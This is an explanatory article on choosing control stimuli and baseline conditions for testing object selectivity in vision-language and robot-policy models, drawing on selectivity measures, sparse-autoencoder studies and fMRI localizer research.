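# Control stimuli and baseline conditions for testing object selectivity in vision-language and robot models

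## What it means for part of a model to respond selectively to an object

Part of a neural network is object-selective if it responds more strongly to one object or class of objects than to stated control conditions. Neuroscientists have long used this idea to describe cells and brain areas that respond to faces or places, and researchers who study artificial networks now apply it to vision-language models (VLMs) and vision-language-action models (VLAs). VLMs take images and text and produce text or a score for how well the image and text match. VLAs are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

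Suppose a unit in a robot policy becomes active whenever a mug is in view. The unit may be responding to something else that scenes with mugs have in common. It may respond to curved edges, or to any object that stands out from its background. It may respond to tables, because the mugs in the training images stood on tables. It may also respond to the word "mug", which the instruction probably contained. If the robot was about to pick the mug up, the activity may be related to the upcoming grasp.

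Each of these explanations requires its own control, because a unit can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest. To test for edges and texture, the researcher uses a scrambled image, which keeps some properties of the original, such as colour or spatial frequency, but destroys the object's form. Pictures of bowls and staplers test whether the unit responds to objects in general, and a picture of the bare table tests whether it responds to the table. To rule out a response to the word, the researcher keeps the picture and changes the instruction. To rule out a response to the grasp, the researcher needs episodes in which the mug stays in view while the arm does something else.

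### How the models work, and which parts researchers measure

VLMs and VLAs commonly start with an image encoder that cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. They also split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. CLIP, a widely used VLM, encodes pictures and text separately and compares the results, so that for one picture and several candidate captions it returns the closest caption. Some versions of CLIP use a convolutional image encoder, which slides filters over the picture instead of cutting it into patches. Generative VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5 put the patch and token vectors into one sequence and pass it through the layers of a language model. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions and feed-forward units transform it within a position. Both add their output to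 a running vector, the residual stream, from which the model produces its answer token by token.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical VLA as a pretrained VLM joined to a separate part that decodes actions. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies that decode actions differently. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 numerical bins. π0.5 uses a second transformer, the action expert, to produce continuous movements. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), the expert has 18 layers, draws on the VLM's tokens at every layer, and turns random noise into a run of 50 actions over ten refinement steps. Each action is seven numbers, three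 for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, so the policy's input depends on what it has just done. This is one reason why "mug in view" and "about to grasp" are so hard to separate.

A component is any part of a model whose activity a researcher measures, such as a unit, an attention head, or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. A component inside a CLIP-style image encoder never receives the prompt, so the word "mug" in the prompt cannot explain its activity. The word can explain a component's activity later in the model, where image patches and words are part of the same sequence.

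Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) exist because single units often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network trained to represent a model's activations using a few active features out of many. Its encoder maps an activation to a sparse list of feature strengths, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per feature (*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues expanded 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and allowed about 64 to be active at a time. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on VLMs such as CLIP and found that the features were much more specific to single concepts than the original units were.

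A feature is part of the SAE, and we only infer that it is also part of the model. Jin and colleagues' SAE explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations at layer 24 of OpenVLA, but when they ran the robot on the SAE's reconstruction of those activations, its success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.2%. The same substitution in π0.5 left success above 95% at every layer they tried. So an SAE's features can explain nearly all the variance and still lack something the policy needs.

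In robot models, a "mug feature" may also be a feature for one training demonstration that happened to include a mug. Swann and colleagues found that the large majority of their SAE features matched memorized sequences from particular demonstrations, while a minority fired across many episodes for an event such as a grasp or an object class entering view. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) divides the general features into reactive ones, which describe the current view or phase of the task, and predictive ones, which carry evidence about later states or actions. A feature that responds to a mug because a grasp is coming would be predictive.

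### Contrast and baseline condition

A contrast is the difference in response between a target condition and a baseline condition. The baseline condition is always an input, the one against which the researcher compares the response to the object. Robotics papers, including the one by Grant and colleagues, also use "baseline" in a different sense, for the success rate of an unmodified policy.

The claim that part of a model is selective for mugs is incomplete without a comparison, such as bowls or scrambled mugs. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter when testing whole models. The study took photographs of objects in which people see a face, selected regions that people did not read as human faces, and asked models to put each region into one of five categories. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Human" for 59.0% of the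 regions, 25.0% of the regions with their tiles shuffled, 12.2% of background crops from the same photographs, and none of the patches of average colour. Subtracting each baseline rate from 59.0% gives a contrast of 34.0, 46.8 or 59.0 percentage points. Qwen2-VL answered "Human" for a similar 51.2% of the regions, but also for 51.5% of backgrounds, 59.0% of shuffled regions and 100% of plain colour patches, so none of its contrasts is positive. These figures describe models' answers, whereas most selectivity research describes components, but the contrast is calculated the same way.

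Before subtracting anything, the researcher has to define the response, because a component produces a value for every token position and, in a robot, for every time step. Grant and colleagues take the largest value over the 50 action tokens in an episode. This favours a component that is strongly active for a moment when the mug appears over one with low, steady activity, whereas an average would favour the steady one.

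### Three measures of selectivity

Write T for a component's mean response to the target images and C for its mean response to the control images. The simplest measure is the difference of means:

D = T − C

A unit that averages 10 on mugs and 8 on bowls has D = 2. D is in units of activation, so it is awkward to compare across layers whose activations differ in size.

The standardised difference, Cohen's d, divides by the spread of responses within the two sets of images:

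d = (T − C) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which for sets of equal size is the square root of the average of the two variances. If s = 4 for the unit's responses to individual pictures, then d = 2/4 = 0.5.

The selectivity index divides by the total response instead:

I = (T − C) / (T + C)

For the same unit, I = 2/18, or about 0.11. When no response is negative, the index runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the unit does not respond to the controls, and 0.5 means it responds three times as strongly to the target as to the controls. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (Lu and Wang, 2025) uses this index, expressed as a percentage, because activation sizes vary from layer to layer.

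The choice matters more than it may seem. Here are three imaginary units:

| Unit | Mean on mugs (T) | Mean on bowls (C) | Spread (s) | D | d | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Unit P has the largest difference, unit Q has the largest d, and unit R has the largest index. A researcher who keeps only the most selective unit will therefore keep a different one under each measure.

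Statistical significance is separate from all three, and a unit with quite a weak preference can still be "significantly selective". With n images in each set, the t statistic equals d × √(n/2). Lu and Wang used 72 images per category to find their selective units, which makes the multiplier 6, so any unit with d above roughly 0.33 passes a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. At that size, if responses are normally distributed, a random mug picture would produce a stronger response than a random bowl picture only about 59 times in 100.

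Grant and colleagues modify d by computing it between robot tasks that contain a concept and tasks that do not, then multiplying it by the fraction of samples in which the feature is among the 64 most active. They do this because a feature with a high average may rarely be among those 64, and then has less influence on what the policy does. However, the modified score can rank a rare but precise feature below a frequent, less precise one. For example, a feature with d = 2.5 and a frequency of 0.1 scores 0.25, while one with d = 1 and a frequency of 0.8 scores 0.8.

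The index has the worst failures, most of them caused by negative activations. If T = 2 and C = −1, then I = 3/1 = 3, far outside the supposed range. If T = 1 and C = −3, then I = 4/(−2) = −2, so a component that clearly responds more to the target gets a negative score. Lu and Wang avoid this problem by measuring after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the SAE features of Swann and colleagues are non-negative for the same reason. Residual-stream values and the units of many transformers can be negative.

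The index can also mislead when responses are tiny. A component with T = 0.02 and C = 0 gets a perfect index of 1, though it hardly responds to anything. Neuroscientists have handled these problems in various ways. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* excludes cases in which the denominator falls below 0.1 or the confidence interval is too wide. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* displays values beyond ±1 as ±1, and for its noisier recordings adds a measure that divides by the pooled standard deviation. Clipping would not correct the component with a score of −2, which would become −1 and still have the wrong sign. For signed activations, d is safer.

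Papers use the name "selectivity index" for different formulas, so readers should check the formula before interpreting a value. *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* defines the index as T/(T + C), on which 0.5 means no preference. A score of 0.2 on that scale is a strong preference for the control, whereas on the scale above it is a mild preference for the target. *The Interaction of Cue Type and Its Associated Behavioral Response* uses the same name for a sum of Cohen's d over time bins, with signs set so that every selective neuron scores above zero. Because this sum is positive by construction, it needs a reference point, which the study gets by shuffling the trial labels 1,000 times.

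### Four claims that are easy to confuse

To show that a component responds to mugs, researchers need only mug pictures that activate it strongly. They often name a feature based on the images that activate it most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) points out that such images provide only correlational evidence. It instead feeds the image encoder a blank white picture, artificially activates the feature, and has the language model describe the result.

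That a component responds selectively is a claim about a contrast, and it holds only for the baseline conditions in that contrast.

Decodability differs from selectivity. It is how well a separate classifier, or probe, can read a property from the model's activations. Swann and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes on OpenVLA recovered states such as object positions with over 90% accuracy at most layers. High decodability does not require any single component to be selective. For example, if 100 units each separate mugs from bowls with a d of only 0.2 and independent noise, one unit alone classifies a picture correctly about 54% of the time. A probe that sums all 100 has a combined d of 0.2 × √100 = 2 and is correct about 84% of the time. Conversely, a component with a large d does make its object decodable, since a threshold on that component is enough, but only against the controls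 in the contrast.

The strongest of the four claims is that the model's behaviour depends on the component. Grant and colleagues show that a model can encode information that barely affects its behaviour. In the late layers of every language-capable policy they studied, a probe could identify the type of prompt the robot had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet on a set of tasks with easily identified objects, one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. On tasks where several goals were possible in the same scene, removing the instruction reduced the same policy's success rate from 98% to 12%. Whether behaviour depends on the encoded information is therefore specific to the model and the task, and high decodability does not predict it.

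Showing that a component responds selectively to an object does not show that the model depends on that component. Lu and Wang acknowledge that they mapped where selective units are without testing what the units contribute, and they suggest testing this with ablation, which removes or replaces a component's activity. Jin and colleagues make the same point about robots, noting that a feature that is active during an event in a video may play no part in causing it. A model may also depend on a component that is not selective. When Grant and colleagues zeroed any single layer of X-VLA, a robot policy, success dropped to 0% on every set of tasks. The policy therefore needs all its layers, but this result does not show what any of them represents. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, accordingly treat reading a feature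 and controlling it as separate questions.

In the literature on probing classifiers, "selectivity" has a second meaning: a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. This difference shows how much of the probe's success comes from its own capacity to memorize. A probe can be highly selective in this sense even if no single component of the activations it reads is selective for anything.

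## What brain imaging found out about baselines

Neuroscientists argued about baseline conditions long before anyone looked for object-selective components in a VLM, partly because of what their scanners measure. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 3 mm on a side, and tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. The signal has no natural zero, so a voxel's value while someone looks at a face means little until researchers compare it with its value in another condition.

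Researchers usually make the comparison by subtraction. Participants perform a target task that includes the process of interest and a control task that includes everything in the target task except that process, and researchers subtract the control response from the target response. *A New Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Localizer for Preoperative Language Mapping* describes subtracting the response to a simpler task to remove activity due to sensation, movement, alertness and non-linguistic thinking.

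Suppose the control task produces a response a, and the target task adds a process that contributes b. Subtraction then gives

(a + b) − a = b

Subtraction works only if adding the new process leaves all the others unchanged, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. If recognising an object also makes participants look at it more closely, the target response becomes a + b + e, where e is the extra activity from looking closely. The subtraction then gives b + e, and the result doesn't show how much of that is b.

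*Experimental design and interpretation of functional neuroimaging studies of cognitive processes* (2009) argues that a contrast between two tasks is easier to interpret when the tasks involve successive processing steps or vary the demand on a single step. It also argues that when the tasks involve different kinds of representation that the brain processes in parallel, the contrast can never identify the neural basis of a cognitive operation. Contrasting faces with houses seems to have this problem. Houses trigger processing of their own, so subtracting the response to houses subtracts that processing as well as what the two responses have in common.

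### Rest as a baseline

Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, tested whether rest is a safe control condition for imaging the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is necessary for normal memory. Rest seems safe because the participant has nothing to do. Stark and Squire compared it with several other baseline conditions in two kinds of memory experiment, one that presented each task in blocks and one that mixed short trials in quick succession.

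Activity in the medial temporal lobe was substantially higher during rest than during simple control tasks, such as judging whether digits are odd or even. As a result, using rest as the baseline shrank the apparent response to memory tasks, removed it, or reversed its sign. For example, suppose a memory task always produces a signal of 105 and the odd-even task produces 102, a contrast of 3. If rest produces 104, the contrast against rest is only 1. If rest produces 105, the contrast is 0, and if rest produces 107, the contrast is −2 and the region appears to deactivate during the memory task.

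The likely explanation is that people lying in a scanner with nothing to do remember things, make plans and daydream. The language-mapping paper advises against passive baselines partly because researchers cannot control these thoughts or even find out what they are. It also advises against them because rest involves so little seeing, hearing and moving that subtracting it from a task leaves most of the task's sensory and motor activity in the result. The paper notes that passive baselines have produced less specific maps of language areas.

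Newman, Twieg and Carpenter (2001), in *Baseline conditions and subtractive logic in neuroimaging*, measured how much the baseline matters by keeping the target task fixed. Eight participants told speech sounds apart in a 4.1-tesla scanner, and the study compared this task with rest, with passive listening and with monitoring tones. Because the target task was the same, any difference between the three activation maps must come from the baseline. In principle, subtracting rest leaves hearing, attention and decision-making in the map along with the processing of speech sounds. Subtracting passive listening removes the hearing, and subtracting tone monitoring should also remove much of the attention and decision-making. Newman and colleagues suggest that differences in baseline tasks may partly explain why imaging studies disagree about which areas are active.

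The control most similar to the test stimulus is not always the best one, because it can remove the response being studied. Stoppelman, Harpaz and Ben-Shachar (2013), in *Do not throw out the baby with the bath water*, compared two baselines for finding brain areas that respond to speech. Reversed speech, a recording played backwards, is a common choice because it is acoustically so similar to the original. Using it as the baseline removed much of the speech response in the frontal and temporal language regions. Using signal-correlated noise, which follows the changes in loudness of speech but has none of its other detail, removed the basic auditory response but kept strong signals in the language regions.

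We can conclude from this that reversed speech removes too much only if we already believe that these regions process language. There is plenty of other evidence for that in well-studied language regions. Someone searching a new robot policy for mug-selective components has much less evidence to draw on. If a component responds equally to mugs and bowls, it could have nothing to do with mugs, or it could represent open containers, in which case bowls were a poor control because they are open containers too.

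### The localizer for object-selective cortex

A functional localizer is a standard set of target and control stimuli for finding the brain areas, or the components of a model, that respond more to the target. For objects, the brain area is the lateral occipital complex (LO), on the outer side of the back of the brain. *A problem of overlap* (Tootell, Echavarria and Nasr, 2015) describes the usual method as comparing isolated objects with scrambled versions of the same pictures.

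*Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* (Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell, 2016) describes one such localizer. It used 37 pictures of everyday objects on a plain grey background, along with scrambled versions made by cutting each picture into a 16 × 16 grid and shuffling the squares. Participants saw blocks of 16 pictures, either all intact or all scrambled, for one second each. Each participant completed six runs of eight blocks, for a total of 768 presentations. Throughout, they had to detect colour changes in a tiny dot at the centre of the screen, which kept their eyes still and gave them the same task in both conditions.

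Intact objects produced more activity in LO, as expected, and also in neighbouring areas, including the fusiform face area (FFA), known for responding to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, known for responding to scenes. The early visual areas V1, V2 and V3, which process simple features such as edges, responded more to the scrambled pictures. Scrambling keeps every pixel of the original but cuts its contours into short pieces and adds new straight edges along the grid, so a scrambled object is in some respects a richer stimulus than an intact one.

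The localizer therefore picks out much more than one area. Tootell and colleagues explain that researchers later found areas with more specific preferences, such as for faces and places, inside the wide strip of cortex that the contrast activates. They now use the name LO for the core that remains after excluding those areas.

Even this core may not be specific to objects. In a group map of 13 people, the region found with the object localizer overlapped by up to 12 mm with the region found with a motion localizer, which contrasts moving with stationary images. Tootell and colleagues suspect that a third area lies between the two and that the coarse resolution of fMRI blurs all three together. In their simulation, blurring a map of three separate areas to 3 mm produced a similar overlap, but they had no finer scans to check it against.

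### Textures that nobody can recognise

Scrambling an image of a mug removes the recognizable object, but it also changes the image's edges and surfaces. To find out how much these simpler changes contribute, Echavarria and colleagues made images that had the surface statistics of objects but did not look like objects.

One study used a model of visual texture that describes a picture with 2,457 numbers, including the amount of detail at different scales and orientations and the correlations between them. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until its statistics matched those of a source picture. They made one set of textures from 32 intact objects and another from scrambled versions of the same objects. Five people then tried to choose the right name for each image from four options. They were correct 93% of the time for the intact objects, but no better than the 25%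 expected from guessing for either set of textures.

Ten people saw the intact objects and both sets of textures in the scanner. These are the mean responses, as the percentage change in signal from a plain grey screen, averaged here over the two hemispheres:

| Images | LO | FFA | V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact objects | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Textures matched to intact objects | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.47 |
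| Textures matched to scrambled objects | 0.41 | 0.45 | 2.07 |

LO responded 33% less strongly to textures matched to scrambled objects than to textures matched to intact objects. V1 responded more strongly to the textures matched to scrambled objects. The localizer produces the same pattern, even though nobody could identify an object in these textures.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the localizer's result simple features might explain. LO's response to intact objects exceeds its response to the scrambled-matched textures by 0.47 points. Its responses to the two sets of textures differ by about 0.21 points, or 44% of that gap. This estimate comes from one experiment and could be too high for two reasons. First, the participants were detecting faint dots, and Echavarria and colleagues point out that this draws attention away from the images and so reduces the influence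 of recognition. Second, the textures matched to intact objects had irregular, rounded outlines derived from the objects' contours, whereas the others were squares, so part of the difference between the textures could be a response to outline.

The second experiment avoided that problem by using only real objects. The researchers scored 300 new object pictures by how closely their statistics resembled those of intact or scrambled objects, and kept the 16 most extreme at each end. The pictures that resembled intact objects had smooth surfaces, and those that resembled scrambled objects had textured ones. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study sorted the pictures the same way, and another five recognised both sets about equally well. In the scanner, LO responded 18% less to the textured objects than to the smooth ones, although all the objects were familiar and recognisable.

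The third experiment did the same for faces, using eight computer-generated faces, each with and without freckles. Across the 15 participants, the mean response to the freckled faces was about 14% weaker in LO and 12% weaker in FFA. V1 responded much more to the freckled faces, so the weaker responses in LO and FFA cannot simply be inherited from V1.

LO still responded more strongly to real objects than to textures with matching statistics, so these results do not mean that it is just a texture detector. The remaining difference may reflect the object's form, or statistics that the texture model leaves out. But the results limit what a researcher can conclude from the localizer alone. An area that responds more to intact than to scrambled objects is responding to something that scrambling destroys, which could be a recognisable shape, a smooth surface, a long unbroken edge or some mixture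 of them. The same limit applies to a unit in an image encoder. The next section covers scrambling methods that destroy less.

### The dispute over localizers

After using a localizer to find a region, researchers typically run a separate main experiment and analyse only the voxels in that region. In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published an exchange about this practice.

In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein, Geng and colleagues (2006) argue that a localizer is often one part of a larger experiment, run separately. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether attention increases the brain's response to faces. The researcher might find a face region by contrasting faces with houses, then show only faces in the main experiment, sometimes attended and sometimes ignored. The full experiment would also include attended and ignored houses, so the researcher could test at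 every voxel whether attention affects the response to faces more than the response to houses. The version with a localizer cannot test this, because it never varies attention to houses. It also misses any effect outside the chosen region. Friston and colleagues conclude that localizers can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased and overly restricted picture of what brain areas do.

Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and Conquer*, reply that testing a few regions gives far more statistical power than testing tens of thousands of voxels. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40,000 voxels, a 0.05 threshold becomes 0.00000125, and an effect must be almost five standard errors from zero to pass. With five regions, the threshold is 0.01, and about 2.6 standard errors are enough. Whole-brain analyses often use less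 strict corrections, but a considerable gap remains. Saxe and colleagues add that hypotheses about a known region are often easier to state and test, and that some of these regions may be distinct components of the mind and brain, worth studying for their own sake. They do not claim that localizers should replace other methods.

Both sides have a point. Searching the whole brain again wastes data if earlier work has established that a region matters for the question, but without that evidence, a restricted search gains power by ignoring places where the answer might be. The history of LO partly supports both sides. The object localizer lumped together several areas with different preferences, the sort of distortion that worried Friston and colleagues, but researchers separated many of those areas by running more localizers, with faces and places as targets.

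In a further commentary, Friston and Henson (2006) wrote that only the practice of imaging neuroscience, not the exchange itself, would resolve the debate. Researchers kept using localizers. In 2015, Tootell and colleagues referred to "literally hundreds" of fMRI studies of LO, with the comparison of intact and scrambled objects as the standard way to find it. The method's popularity is not evidence that it identifies the right regions.

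### Testing brain areas with edited images

A brain region that responds to pictures of surfing might be responding to water, just as a model unit that responds to pictures of mugs might be responding to tables. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) addresses such questions with BrainTRACE, an automated system that builds a custom set of controls for each concept.

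For every concept, the system generates several hundred pictures that contain it. A language model also proposes ten related concepts, and the system generates pictures of those without the target. For surfing, the related concepts might include a beach, a wave or a man fishing. An image editor then removes or replaces the target in some of the original pictures and keeps the rest of each picture as similar as possible. If the target is text, it might replace the words on a street sign with shapes. Another model checks whether the target is present in each image.

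A model trained on earlier fMRI recordings predicts how each of about 40,000 voxels would respond to these generated images, which nobody views in a scanner. BrainTRACE then calculates two measures for each voxel. The first is how far its average response to the target exceeds its response to the ten related pictures that activate it most. The second is how far its response to each original picture exceeds its response to the edit of that picture that activates it most. The voxel's specificity score is the average of the two measures.

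The study applied this test to 260 concepts. For one participant, it first chose regions with an earlier method, MindSimulator, which selects voxels with a strong predicted response to the concept. It counted a region as a false positive if the response was strong but the specificity score was negative. With MindSimulator, 73.4% of the regions were false positives, compared with 23% with BrainTRACE's ranking. The share of concepts with a region that passed rose from 26.6% with MindSimulator to 38.7% with BrainTRACE.

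The improvement is smaller than it appears. MindSimulator's two percentages add up to 100, but BrainTRACE's add up to only 61.7 because BrainTRACE reports no region when a concept does poorly on the training images. About 37% of the regions it does report fail. BrainTRACE also chooses voxels by the same kind of score it uses to judge them, which should give it an advantage over a method that does not, even on new images.

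"False positive" is also a strong term for what the test detects. If a voxel's responses to about 90 related pictures follow a normal distribution, the ten strongest will average roughly 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A voxel can therefore respond much more strongly to the target than to the related pictures, with a Cohen's d of 1.5, and still fail this part of the test. The high failure rate is good evidence that strong activation does not guarantee specificity, but weaker evidence that most of these regions have no real preference for their concept.

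Real recordings support part of the result. The dataset contains fMRI responses to thousands of natural photographs, and the researchers found some that showed the target or a related concept. On these, the regions for BrainTRACE's 50 best concepts had an average specificity score of 0.71, compared with 0.27 for MindSimulator's. The edited images have no such check, because their scores come entirely from predicted responses. The predictions could be wrong for edited images in particular, which may look unlike any photograph in the dataset. Golbari and colleagues also acknowledge that a region can pass because nobody thought of the right alternative. Many of the remaining false positives involved broad properties such as sky and reflections, for which the system often failed to generate related pictures without the target.

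### Applying this to models

Models do not have the measurement problems of fMRI. Researchers can read the activity of each unit directly, whereas fMRI measures blood flow and averages over many neurons in each voxel. The overlap between LO and the motion area may therefore come from blurring, but if a single model unit responds to both objects and motion, blurring cannot be the reason. An image encoder also normally gives the same response each time it receives the same picture, though some robot policies vary between runs. The action expert in π0.5, for example, starts from random noise, so researchers have to fix the noise or average over many runs.

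Models can be measured quickly, which also changes the terms of the 2006 dispute. A researcher can show a model every combination of object, background and instruction in an afternoon, so there is little reason to leave conditions out. The argument from statistical power is also weaker, since the researcher can add images until even small effects are clear. Multiple testing remains a problem, however. If none of the 32,768 SAE features that Jin and colleagues extracted from OpenVLA had any preference for mugs, a test at the 0.05 level would still pick out about 1,600 of them. Edited images are more useful for testing models than brains because the researcher can run each edit through the model and record the actual response, though the edits themselves can still be poor.

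The assumption of pure insertion is no safer in a transformer than in a brain. An attention head's weights always add up to one, so when one patch gets more attention, the others get less in total. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over ten patches of bare table, with a weight of 0.1 on each. A mug then appears in one patch and gets nine times as much attention as each of the others. The mug's patch now has a weight of 0.5, and the nine table patches have about 0.06 each, little more than half of what they had before. Subtracting the response to the bare table therefore removes more than the table contributed to the response with the mug.

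The problem that Stark and Squire found with rest also arises in models, because a model's response to a blank picture is generally not zero. Units typically add a constant, called a bias, to their input. A transformer image encoder also adds information about each patch's position, and a generative VLM receives the words of the prompt whatever the picture shows. If a component averages 4 on blank pictures, 3 on mugs and 1 on scrambled mugs, its contrast for mugs is 2 against the scrambled pictures and −1 against the blank ones. A blank picture may also be an unusual input for a model trained on photographs, and can lead to strange answers, as plain colour patches did for Qwen2-VL in the test by Chen and colleagues.

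## Choosing and checking control images

A control image should match the target image in every respect that could explain the component's response, except the one the researcher is testing. The table lists nine kinds of control image for a component that may be selective for mugs, ordered roughly from weakest to strictest.

| Control | How to make it | What it preserves | What it destroys | Explanation it excludes |
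|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or mean-colour image | Fill the frame with one colour | Average brightness | All contrast and detail | A constant response that ignores the picture |
| Noise | Draw random pixel values, or shuffle the picture's own pixels | Contrast and, with shuffling, the exact mix of colours | Edges, gradients, spatial frequencies | Colour or contrast alone |
| Phase-scrambled image | Randomise the phases of the Fourier transform | Amount of detail at each scale and orientation | Edges, outline, location of the contrast | Spatial frequency and orientation |
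| Tile-scrambled image | Cut the picture into squares and shuffle them | Detail within each square | Arrangement, long edges | Local colours and short edges |
| Synthesised texture | Adjust noise until its texture statistics match | Correlations between scales and orientations | Outline and layout | Surface texture |
| Warped image | Bend the object smoothly until nobody can name it | A single closed shape with a similar surface | Recognisable form | Any compact, object-like shape |
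| Background crop | Cut an object-free region from the same photograph | Lighting, camera and materials | The object and the layout | The general setting |
| Object removed | Mask the mug and inpaint the gap | Everything outside the mask | The object | The rest of the scene |
| Different object in the same place | Replace the mug with, say, a stapler of the same size | The scene and the presence of an object | The object's identity | Any object in that position |

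The order is rough because the controls test different things, and a component can pass a strict one but fail a weak one. For example, it could respond more to mugs than to staplers in the same place, but even more to noise.

### Blank images and noise

A blank image shows whether a component's response depends on the picture at all, but its colour matters. Image encoders usually subtract the average colour of their training images and divide by the standard deviation, so a picture in that average colour reaches the first layer as zeros. A white picture reaches CLIP's first layer as values of around 2. Researchers can also blank out part of a picture. *RECAP* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in VLMs, uses a 14 × 14 grid that matches the models' typical visual tokens and replaces random squares with mean grey.

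Random noise has about equal energy at all spatial frequencies, whereas most of the energy in a photograph is in its coarse structure. One control in *SelfThinker* (2026) is to shuffle all of a picture's pixels, which is a little stricter because it keeps the original colours exactly.

Neither control shows how an irrelevant photograph affects the model. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had VLMs rate words for concreteness and for how readily they evoke an image, with various pictures attached. Photographs that belonged to other words generally led to larger errors than a white image or no image, but the comparison with noise gave mixed results. Photographs that matched the word instead raised the ratings. With only a blank control, the study could not have separated the effect of a matching photograph from the effect of any photograph.

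### Phase scrambling

A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves with different spacings and directions. Each wave has an amplitude A, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall:

F(u, v) = A(u, v) × e^(iφ(u, v))

Here u and v are the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies. To scramble a picture:

1. Resize it to the model's input size and compute F for each colour channel.
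2. Draw a random angle θ(u, v) for each wave, with θ(−u, −v) = −θ(u, v) so that the result contains only real numbers, and θ(0, 0) = 0 so that the mean stays the same.
3. Add θ to φ, using the same angles in all three channels to preserve the correlations between colours.
4. Apply the inverse transform and clip any pixel values that fall outside the permitted range.

The amplitudes do not change, so the scrambled picture has the same mean and root-mean-square (RMS) contrast (the standard deviation of its pixel values) as the original. Clipping can alter both slightly.

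However, the phases also determine where the contrast is in the picture. Suppose a mug covers 20% of the frame and the rest is plain grey, matching the mug's average brightness. Phase scrambling spreads the mug's variance over the whole frame. Where the mug was, contrast falls to √0.2, or about 45%, of its original value, and the plain background fills with cloudy texture. A component that responds less to this control may be reacting to the lower contrast in the mug's original location.

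Local phase scrambling reduces this problem. *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* describes dividing a 400 × 400 picture into an 8 × 8 grid and scrambling the phases in each 50-pixel window separately. *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)* used the same method and reports that it preserves the image's spatial extent and its overall spatial frequency and orientation content. The drawback is that scrambling creates new borders between windows.

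### Tile scrambling and the model's patches

Tile scrambling is simpler, though the researcher should again resize the picture to the model's input size before cutting it into tiles. Lawrence, Zamboni and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns*, used a careful version to find object-selective cortex. They shuffled and rotated only the squares inside the object's convex hull, the outline a rubber band would take if stretched around it. This kept the object's rough shape and stopped pieces of plain background from landing in the middle of it. They then applied the same slight blur to the intact and scrambled pictures.

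The size and position of the tiles matter for a transformer in a way they do not for a brain, because the transformer divides the image into fixed patches. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into a 24 × 24 grid of 14-pixel patches. An 8 × 8 scramble makes 42-pixel tiles, each three patches wide, so the tile borders line up with patch borders. A 16 × 16 scramble, like the one in the fMRI object localizer, makes 21-pixel tiles, whose borders cut through five of every nine patches.

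When the tiles align with the patches, shuffling changes the patches' positions but not their contents. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, point out that this is equivalent to shuffling the position information that the model adds to the patches. Their vision transformers classified shuffled pictures far more accurately than the 0.1% expected from guessing, sometimes with high confidence even when people could not recognise the picture. One transformer trained entirely on shuffled pictures classified 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, about 5 percentage points below the same model trained on intact pictures.

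The model may therefore still recognize a mug in an aligned scramble. If a mug-selective component responds equally to the intact and scrambled images, the contrast between them is zero, and a researcher relying on that contrast would wrongly discard the component. Qin and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their result may not fully apply to every VLM's encoder.

Misaligned tiles break up the contents of patches but also add edges inside them, so a component that responds to edges may respond more to the scrambled picture than to the intact one, as V1 does. Comparing aligned and misaligned scrambles helps show what a component depends on. If it responds more to the intact mug than to the misaligned scramble, but equally to the intact mug and the aligned scramble, it probably depends on what is inside individual patches rather than on how the patches fit together.

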